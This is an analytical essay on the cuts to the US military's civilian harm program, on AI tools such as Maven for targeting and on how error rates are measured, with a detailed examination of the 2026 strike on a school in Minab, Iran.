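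Central Command also seems to have been skeptical at first and to have come to value the staff later, though different people may have been speaking. By the summer of 2023, officials there had told GAO that the command was already reducing civilian harm and that the plan might be more useful to commands without recent combat experience. Special Operations Command officials said there was no deficiency to fix. The Department objected that these statements didn't represent the commands' views, and GAO added a comment from a more senior Central Command official that the plan had helped expand the command's efforts. By early 2025, Central Command wanted to keep its whole team.

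The inspector general rated the work on targeting and misidentification by whether tasks were finished, so the ratings are little help in judging whether civilian harm staff changed strike decisions. A command could get credit for publishing a red team policy even if the red team never changed anyone's mind.

### Why there is no measured effect

Officials at several commands told GAO that they didn't know what improvement under the action plan would look like. The Department rejected GAO's 2024 recommendation to set performance goals and measures, arguing that progress on the plan's actions was an appropriate measure. It also said that goals based on observed civilian harm would be "infeasible" because recent operations had caused few cases. The recommendation was still open in October 2024, when GAO noted that the Department had taken no further action.

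The Department had a point about small numbers. Suppose better checks reduce misidentification from 4% of strikes to 3%. US Africa Command carried out a little over 225 strikes in Somalia between 2017 and April 2023, so the improvement would have meant about seven errors instead of nine. A difference of two could easily be due to chance. US forces carried out about 5,000 strikes in the first 12 days of the 1991 Gulf War, so the same improvement would have meant 150 errors instead of 200. That difference is large enough to notice if someone counts the errors consistently.

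A large war would therefore be the best time to measure the program's effect, but the Department had lost most of the program's staff by the time the United States fought one in Iran.

GAO replied that it had not asked for goals based on casualty counts. Its example goals included training a certain share of unit commanders by a set date. Progress on that goal would have been easy to track but would have shown effort more than results.

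The Department could have run a better test in a peacetime exercise. It could have added schools and clinics falsely labeled as military sites to the target list, then counted how many the targeting staff caught with and without a civilian harm team. The same exercise could have tested software. No such test appears in the public record.

The staff most likely changed some decisions at Central Command and very few elsewhere, since most commands were not carrying out strikes. The size of the effect is unknown, and it came mainly from the teams at the commands, not from the Center. Wes Bryant, the Center's former assessments chief, told The Intercept that it has had "little to no influence" on operations since Hegseth took over. The law protects the Center, which was probably the part of the program furthest from strikes.

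### The Center's tools for Maven

The Department of War has published the Center's report for fiscal year 2025, which was still unreleased when The Intercept described it in July 2026. The report describes two tools for preventing civilian harm, a function that outside accounts of Maven don't mention.

One is a civilian environment layer, which adds information about civilians to the map that commanders and their staff share. The idea came from Army civil affairs soldiers, who work with local populations and had tried it in large exercises. The Center turned it into a model for targeting, intelligence and planning staff. It sent an artillery targeting specialist to two corps exercises to adapt the model for work with NATO allies, and another specialist prepared a version for combatant command headquarters.

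The tool is an improvement if it shows a clinic on the same screen as the proposed target, because a targeting officer then doesn't have to ask a separate office or open a separate database. One defense official told The Intercept that the tool provided a "better layer of protection" for civilians.

But the layer can show only what is in its data. The Department of War doesn't say where the data come from, how often anyone updates them, or whether the software raises an alert when a target overlaps with a civilian site. It also doesn't say whether any command used the layer in real strikes.

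The other tool is an AI assistant. The Center gave AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, access to its knowledge base on civilian harm so that staff could quickly analyze information about civilians during operations. The Center then worked with a company to test a version inside Maven during Scarlet Dragon, an XVIII Airborne Corps innovation exercise. Three other corps later asked for access to improved versions.

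### What the 97% figure measures

During the exercise, civil affairs staff cut the time they needed for "validating civilian environment information" by 97%, according to the Department of War. Validating means checking information that someone has already collected. The Intercept described the cut as applying to the time needed to produce civilian assessments, which can also include finding the information and judging what a strike would do to the people there.

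The Department of War reports a 97% cut in time but doesn't say how many hours the work took, how many entries were checked, how many staff were involved or how it defined a validated entry. A cut that large would shorten a ten-hour job to 18 minutes, which could be very useful to a small staff. Whether it protects anyone depends on how the tool saves the time.

Suppose staff have to validate 1,000 entries on civilian sites, of which 50 are out of date. At ten minutes each, the job takes 167 hours. With the tool it takes five hours, or 18 seconds per entry, a 97% saving regardless of how the tool checks the entries. If it compares each entry with this month's imagery and a current list from an aid group, it might catch most of the 50. If it compares three databases that all copied the same old records, it will find no discrepancies and approve all 1,000 entries, including the 50 that are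 out of date.

| Question | Published result | How an exercise could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much time does the tool save? | 97% on validation | Already measured |
| Are the validated entries correct? | None | Compare them with sites whose current use is known |
| How many civilian sites does it miss? | None | Leave known schools and clinics out of the starting data |
| How often does it wrongly protect a military site? | None | Include military buildings that look civilian |
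| Does it change targeting decisions? | None | Give two teams the same target list and only one of them the tool |

The Center also found a "ubiquitous gap" in how realistically exercises represent civilians. A tool can work well in an exercise with a few fixed schools and hospitals but work poorly in a city where families have moved into warehouses. The Center therefore began developing a more realistic civilian model, but the Department of War doesn't say whether Scarlet Dragon used it.

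### How much of the work software could take over

Software could probably do much of the collecting, sorting and displaying of information. This would help most in a large war, where even the program's supporters had no good way to handle the number of targets. One official at Indo-Pacific Command asked GAO how anyone could avoid misidentification in each of hundreds or thousands of strikes.

| Work | What software could do | What would still need people |
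|---|---|---|
| Civilian environment analysis | Combine maps, imagery and population data, and flag changes | Get information from local sources and resolve conflicting accounts |
| Red team | Suggest other explanations for what the images show | Look for new evidence and persuade a commander to wait |
| Harm assessment | Match reports of harm with strike records | Interview witnesses and judge whether sources are reliable |
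| Lessons and data | Find patterns across many incidents | Record each incident fully and correct the source of the error |

The red team is the hardest to replace with software. A language model can raise objections to every target on a list, for example that a suspected missile store might be a school. But if it has only the folder the first analyst used, it can't independently check whether those objections are right. It may also raise so many weak objections that staff stop reading them. A human red team can call someone who knows the town, and a commander may find it harder to ignore a colleague than a warning on a screen.

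The Center's tools also depended on its staff. Its specialists adapted the civilian layer to each headquarters, and in fiscal year 2024 it had two contractors who looked for promising technology and helped test it. The nine staff left at the end of fiscal year 2025 included no contractors. If three more corps adopt the assistant, someone will have to update its knowledge base and find out when it is wrong. That work grows with the number of users, so the tools are a better reason to shrink the civilian harm staff than to nearly eliminate it.

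### Why unrecorded errors make AI harder to correct and test

A record of a strike on the wrong building can improve later strikes that rely on the same data only if it links the reported harm to the target entry, the source of the identification and the software version. Without those links, the command may learn that it hit a clinic but not that 30 other target entries came from the same outdated survey.

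The action plan came close to requiring such a record. It directed the Joint Staff to ensure that command systems could send the "digital footprint" of operations to the new data platform for later reviews and investigations. That data could have shown what Maven recommended and what staff did next, but the Army stopped work on the platform that was meant to receive it. The Center has since looked at whether existing systems could perform some of the platform's functions.

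The military also needs records of harm to calculate how often its AI is wrong in the field. The error rate is the number of wrong targets divided by the number of recommended targets that US forces struck, so it is accurate only if the count of wrong targets is accurate.

Suppose US forces strike 2,000 targets recommended by software and 60 of them are misidentified, a true error rate of 3%. If a well-staffed assessment cell confirms 15 of the 60, the measured rate is 0.75%. If the command then cuts the cell and confirms only three, the measured rate falls to 0.15%, and the software appears five times more accurate even though it has not changed.

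Incomplete records also make comparisons between versions of a model misleading. A new version may look better because troops used it in a region with few journalists and aid workers to report mistakes. Developers who retrain the model on confirmed strikes could then train it to treat the unreported mistakes as correct.

One partial remedy is to report a range. According to GAO, the US military usually settles on a single estimate of civilian casualties and relies mainly on its own records, while outside groups often give a range and also use local news, social media and video. Two of the studies behind the action plan recommended ranges, but the Department left that recommendation out of the plan. A Joint Staff official told GAO that a single confirmed estimate is more accurate than an unconfirmed range. For testing AI, reporting a range would be more honest. If staff confirmed 15 misidentified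 targets and had credible reports of 45 more, they could report an error rate between 0.75% and 3%.

A study the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses suggested that large wars may require broad estimates of harm instead of an assessment of each incident. Broad estimates can help a commander see that an area has suffered heavily, but they can't show which entry on a target list was wrong, so they are of little use for correcting the list or testing a model. The Department could use broad estimates for the total and investigate a random sample of strikes in detail to estimate the error rate.

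Individual commands still keep records, and the Department of War (2026) still publishes an annual report on civilian casualties. In its report for 2025, the department wrote that it draws lessons from its operations. But by abandoning the data platform, it gave up the chance to combine the commands' records, just as AI began to produce targets from data shared across several commands.

Tests before deployment can fill some of the gap. Developers can test a model on old imagery of sites whose use is known. The Department has also revised its safety standard for new weapons to make testing account for civilians, although the standard probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. Neither kind of test shows how a model performs when an enemy hides its launchers, families move and the records are two years old.

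Commands could also learn from targets they reject. If a red team rejects 40 of 1,000 recommended targets because the buildings are civilian, developers can use those 40 errors to improve the software before anyone is hurt. This requires the command to record the reason for each rejection, send it to whoever maintains the software, and have someone with enough time to examine the targets closely.

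## What the campaigns in Yemen and Iran show

Central Command ran both of the large air campaigns that followed the first cuts, one against the Houthis in Yemen in spring 2025 and one against Iran in 2026. Critics of the cuts would expect these campaigns to include more strikes on wrongly identified targets, while supporters would expect the older checks to have kept working. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, is the most serious evidence against the supporters, because the older checks missed an error that a recent photograph would have exposed. The strike doesn't prove the critics' case, because US forces made similar errors before the cuts and the staff who left might have missed this one too.

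### Yemen in spring 2025

The Department counts 153 civilians killed and 243 wounded in the Yemen campaign, while Airwars counts at least 224 killed. The Department's death count is about two-thirds of Airwars' minimum, a high share for a military that had long acknowledged very few cases. Critics of the cuts would have predicted a wider gap, since fewer people were left to assess reports of harm.

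A few large strikes can account for much of either total, though. In April 2025, a US strike on a migrant detention center in northwestern Yemen killed at least 61 African migrants, ProPublica reported. If both counts include those 61 deaths, the strike accounts for 27% of Airwars' total and 40% of the Department's. Even a command with few people counting casualties would find it hard to leave out that many deaths. Amnesty International considers the attack indiscriminate and has called for a war crimes investigation.

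The campaign also came too early to show the full effect of the cuts. It began in mid-March 2025, about three weeks after Hegseth dismissed two of the services' top lawyers. Former personnel told ProPublica that the civilian harm program was already collapsing by late February, but the Center was still advising Central Command's assessment cell during the campaign.

The number of Central Command's civilian harm staff who still worked on targets when the bombing began is not publicly known. The detention center strike counts partly against the program if most of them did, but it supports the critics if they had already left or commanders had stopped listening to them.

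### Iran in 2026

By the time US forces attacked Iran, the program had about two dozen staff. The campaign was also much larger, with more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. In May 2026, Central Command said it had one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions.

The Department has confirmed that it used Maven in the campaign. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described the system's role at a Palantir conference on March 12, according to Klare. Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, a technology news site. US forces struck a similar number of targets that day, but the reports don't show how many of the suggested targets were among those struck, or how many were already on the military's own lists.

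Central Command's figure of one investigation is a poor measure of how many civilians its strikes harmed. By March, US and Israeli strikes had killed more than 1,200 civilians, including nearly 200 children, according to a count by the Human Rights Activists News Agency that ProPublica cited. The agency had hundreds more deaths under review. The school in Minab would account for about 13% of the deaths counted by then. Israel was responsible for some of the others, and some people may have died in lawful attacks on military targets. Even so, more than one US strike in the campaign probably warranted a formal investigation.

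Airwars counts incidents in which public sources report civilian harm, while Central Command's figure covers only formal investigations still open on a particular date. The first number will normally be much larger, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many cases the command ignored.

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, an expert panel created by the UN Human Rights Council, attributed a second deadly strike to the United States. Precision missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in the town of Lamerd on February 28, killing 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Central Command denies carrying out the strike. If the mission is right, at least one other US strike should have been under investigation.

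### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school is in southern Iran, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The provincial governor said the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the war began (The Philadelphia Inquirer, March 2026). Between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

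Three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved students to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room. It isn't known whether anyone assessed the first impact before the other two missiles were launched.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, though President Trump first blamed Iran. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, verified video of one hitting the base next door. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the military was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area.

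No one has produced a final death toll. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives the two lowest and most detailed counts, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the Iranian state media figure. Other outlets published higher totals in March, including OPB in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) and the Asser Institute in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

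| Who counted | Killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children | Shalev |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168, most of them children | Gulf News |
| Iranian health officials | More than 165, most of them under 12 | ProPublica |
| Not stated | At least 165 | OPB |
| Not stated | At least 175 | The Philadelphia Inquirer, Asser Institute |

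The mission's figure of 157 is probably the best, because it came months after the first reports and nearly matches the prosecutor's count. That count includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician as well as the children, but its categories add up to 155, one off the prosecutor's total. These differences don't affect the question of what went wrong.

### The building and its record

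The school building was once part of the Guard base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, and it also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters finding cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

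In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press assessment that the school still lay within the same walled compound as the base, although a fence separated them. This may help explain the mistake, because an analyst who identified the target by its outer wall could have included the school.

The school also belonged to a group of more than 30 schools that serve families closely tied to the Guard or other state institutions. Those ties don't make it a lawful target. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, found nothing to suggest that anyone was using the building for military purposes.

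People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. A person familiar with the findings gave a similar account in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Officers at Central Command reportedly used the data to create coordinates without checking whether it was current. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached the command.

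Years before the strike, a US intelligence analyst saw changes at the site and wrote a note about them, according to a later Los Angeles Times report described by The Decoder. The people preparing the strike missed the note, and the systems that held the relevant information did not share data.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that a "cascade" of preventable failures had led to the strike. This is consistent with the other reports, in which the error passed through at least two organizations and several people could have stopped it.

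The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. It also found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The State Department said it gave the mission's findings no credibility, and the White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense". The responses Gulf News quoted don't address the evidence about the building.

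Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. Just Security argues that a mistake based on old data would probably lack the required intent, and that dereliction of duty is a more realistic charge. Bo, however, argues that the failure to verify was so obvious that it could be evidence of intent or recklessness. All three think US forces probably did too little to check what the building was, which is the failure relevant to the cuts.

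### The unpublished investigation

A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation in March, OPB reported. Officials expected the investigation to take months and include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. In May Admiral Cooper told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". The administration still hasn't directly accepted responsibility.

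By July, members of Congress were demanding the findings of the Pentagon's probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military had also delayed a standard intelligence review related to the strike, according to CNN reporting described in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

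In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the release of the Minab school report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to the summary in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Department does not appear to have published it since.

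Wes Bryant told ProPublica that the civilian harm program's advisers would have helped with an immediate inquiry and transparent public statements. More staff might have sped up the early work. But if Bloomberg is right, Hegseth's advisers chose the later delay, and a larger program could not have reversed that decision. Delaying the intelligence review could do more practical harm if the review was meant to establish how the old label went uncorrected, because other buildings may have labels just as old.

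### Whether the lost staff would have caught the error

Accounts of the strike offer five explanations, which can overlap. The important questions about each are how well the evidence supports it and whether the Department had cut a function that would probably have caught the error.

Outdated data is the best-supported explanation, although it rests on leaks from an unpublished investigation. Keeping the target database current was mainly the Defense Intelligence Agency's job, and the agency was not part of the civilian harm cuts. The error also predates the cuts by years. When the Department released its action plan in August 2022, the school had already been separate from the base for at least six years, and nobody corrected the label while the program was growing.

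So the cuts did not create the bad record. They could only have removed people who might have found it before the strike.

No public account shows whether the school was on the no-strike list or whether anyone mapped civilian life around the base before the war. Central Command no longer had a full civilian harm team to do this work.

A full team would probably have noticed the school. The base was a fixed military site and an obvious target in a war with Iran, so the buildings around it would have been among the first places to check. The team was also supposed to use public sources, and the school appeared in several of them.

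Noticing the school would not have been enough. The analyst who wrote the note apparently noticed the changes too, but the information never reached the people planning the strike. To prevent the strike, the team would have had to look at the site, recognize the school and get the correction into the target folder in time. Suppose the chances of these steps were 80%, 95% and 50%. The team would have had a 38% chance of preventing the strike. If working beside the targeting staff raised the last figure to 90%, the overall chance would have been 68%.

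These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the team's place in the command matters. If Central Command had kept civilian environment and red team analysts in its targeting work, as in the earlier Yemen campaign, those analysts could have taken a correction directly to the people building the folder, without relying on it to reach them through the databases.

A red team could also have caught the error by looking at recent images without the military label. The painted walls and sports field would have been hard to explain on a naval base. But a red team could not have examined every target in a campaign of this size, and it might not have picked this one, because the base was well known and probably looked like an easy case.

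Speed explains the Minab strike less well than it explains many others. The target was a fixed building, and the strike came in the first hours of a campaign that the United States had time to prepare, so no one had to identify the building in the minutes before launch. Just Security describes the failure as one of target development, the early phase in which analysts confirm what a target is.

The size of the campaign may still have mattered during preparation. Central Command's analysts had hundreds of new locations to process in the weeks before the war, and they may have spent less time on sites that already had a label. No public record shows how long anyone spent on this site. More civilian harm staff would have added some capacity, but the command would have had the same long list of targets.

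Speed may also explain the second and third missiles. If the crews programmed all three in advance, nobody had a chance to react to what the first one hit, and a civilian harm adviser could not have helped at that point either.

Reports about the role of AI in the strike have changed. In March, officials said an AI-assisted system was unlikely to be the source of the error. The Asser Institute, summarizing reporting by The New York Times, wrote that the attack was not necessarily carried out with Maven's Claude-powered tools. Semafor's sources blamed humans. Semafor added that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the Guard base was neither. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role.

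By October, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This is his informed opinion, not a finding of the investigation.

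The earlier and later reports can both be right. Maven could have recommended the building because the Defense Intelligence Agency's data already labeled it a military target. In that case the software repeated a human error, and US forces would probably have struck the school even if planners had used the same data without Maven.

Maven would be more at fault if it had ranked the site higher than people would have, or displayed the label in a way that discouraged them from checking its age. Just Security warns that such a tool could give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". That is plausible, but no published evidence shows that it happened here. There is also no public evidence that an AI model misidentified the school as a military building from images.

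Software might have prevented the strike. Bo writes that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt users to check newer imagery. If Maven had such a feature, investigators would need to establish whether someone had turned it off, ignored it or never set it up. Any of these would be a human failure in the use of AI, which neither "AI error" nor "human error" describes well.

The checks most likely to have caught a bad recommendation from Maven might also have caught the stale data, because both required someone to compare the label with the actual building. The Department had cut many of the people whose job was to do that. This is the strongest link between the cuts and AI-assisted targeting in the Minab case, and it holds even if Maven worked as designed.

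No public information shows what a lawyer saw or said about this target. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the old classification would not have revealed the error. If the target folder described an unoccupied military building, the strike could also have looked proportionate.

The changes to the legal corps probably had less to do with what happened in Minab than any of the other changes since early 2025. A lawyer who asked for the date of the latest image might have exposed the problem, but there is no evidence that fear of dismissal stopped anyone from asking, and the dismissed Judge Advocates General did not review individual strikes.

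### What Minab means for each side

The attack in Minab is hard to reconcile with the Department's most confident statements. If Central Command updated its imagery as regularly as General Grynkewich said European Command did, the practice failed there. Admiral Cooper said dozens or hundreds of people helped protect civilians, but none of them stopped an attack on a building that had been a school for about a decade.

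They can still defend the more modest claim that US targeting has always produced some errors like this one, and that the civilian harm program might not have eliminated them. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. In 2015 the crew of a US gunship mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and fired on it for more than an hour, killing 42 people.

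The Department created the program because of errors like these, so the fact that they happened before 2022 supports the critics' case for having it. But critics still need to show that the program would have worked. Civilian environment analysis was designed to catch errors like the one at Minab. The public evidence supports the claim that a full team would have had a fair chance of catching it, but not that the strike would have been avoided without the cuts.

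### Why casualty totals cannot settle the question

The totals for Yemen and Iran are hard to interpret because much else differed between the two wars. US forces attacked an armed group in Yemen and a large state in Iran, and the targets, weapons and distances between military sites and homes were different. A higher toll in Iran could reflect any of these differences.

The number of strikes also matters. In Somalia, conflict monitors recorded 21 US strikes and 189 deaths in 2024, according to ProPublica. In the first year of Trump's second term, the United States carried out at least 125 strikes there, with as many as 359 reported deaths. Total deaths rose by up to 90%, but deaths per strike fell from nine to about three. These figures include both fighters and civilians, so neither trend shows whether US forces identified their targets more or less accurately.

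As staffing changed, the administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and broadened the categories of targets, officials told ProPublica. Both changes could raise civilian deaths even with a fully staffed program.

The spread of AI is another complication. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), studied early experiments with military AI in Somalia, well before the cuts. It found that civilian harm increased when the technology arrived and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, but if AI contributed, some of the harm in Iran might have occurred even if no staff had been cut.

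The official totals are also biased in the Department's favor, because a smaller staff will confirm fewer cases. One investigation from 13,629 munitions could mean that the strikes were very accurate, or that few people were left to examine reports of harm. Minab stands out partly because more than 100 children died and there was clear video, which made it impossible to miss.

A single disaster is also only weak evidence that the rate of error went up, because one could have been likely at the old rate too. Suppose that before the cuts, US forces made one error on the scale of Minab for every 10,000 munitions. With 13,629 munitions, the chance of at least one such error would be about 74%. If the cuts doubled the rate, the chance would rise to about 93%.

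The unpublished Minab report could be more useful than any casualty count if it shows how the error got through: when someone last checked the building, whether the school was on the no-strike list, what Maven displayed, and who saw it before the launch. A former member of Central Command's old civilian harm team could then say at which point, if any, the team would have stepped in.
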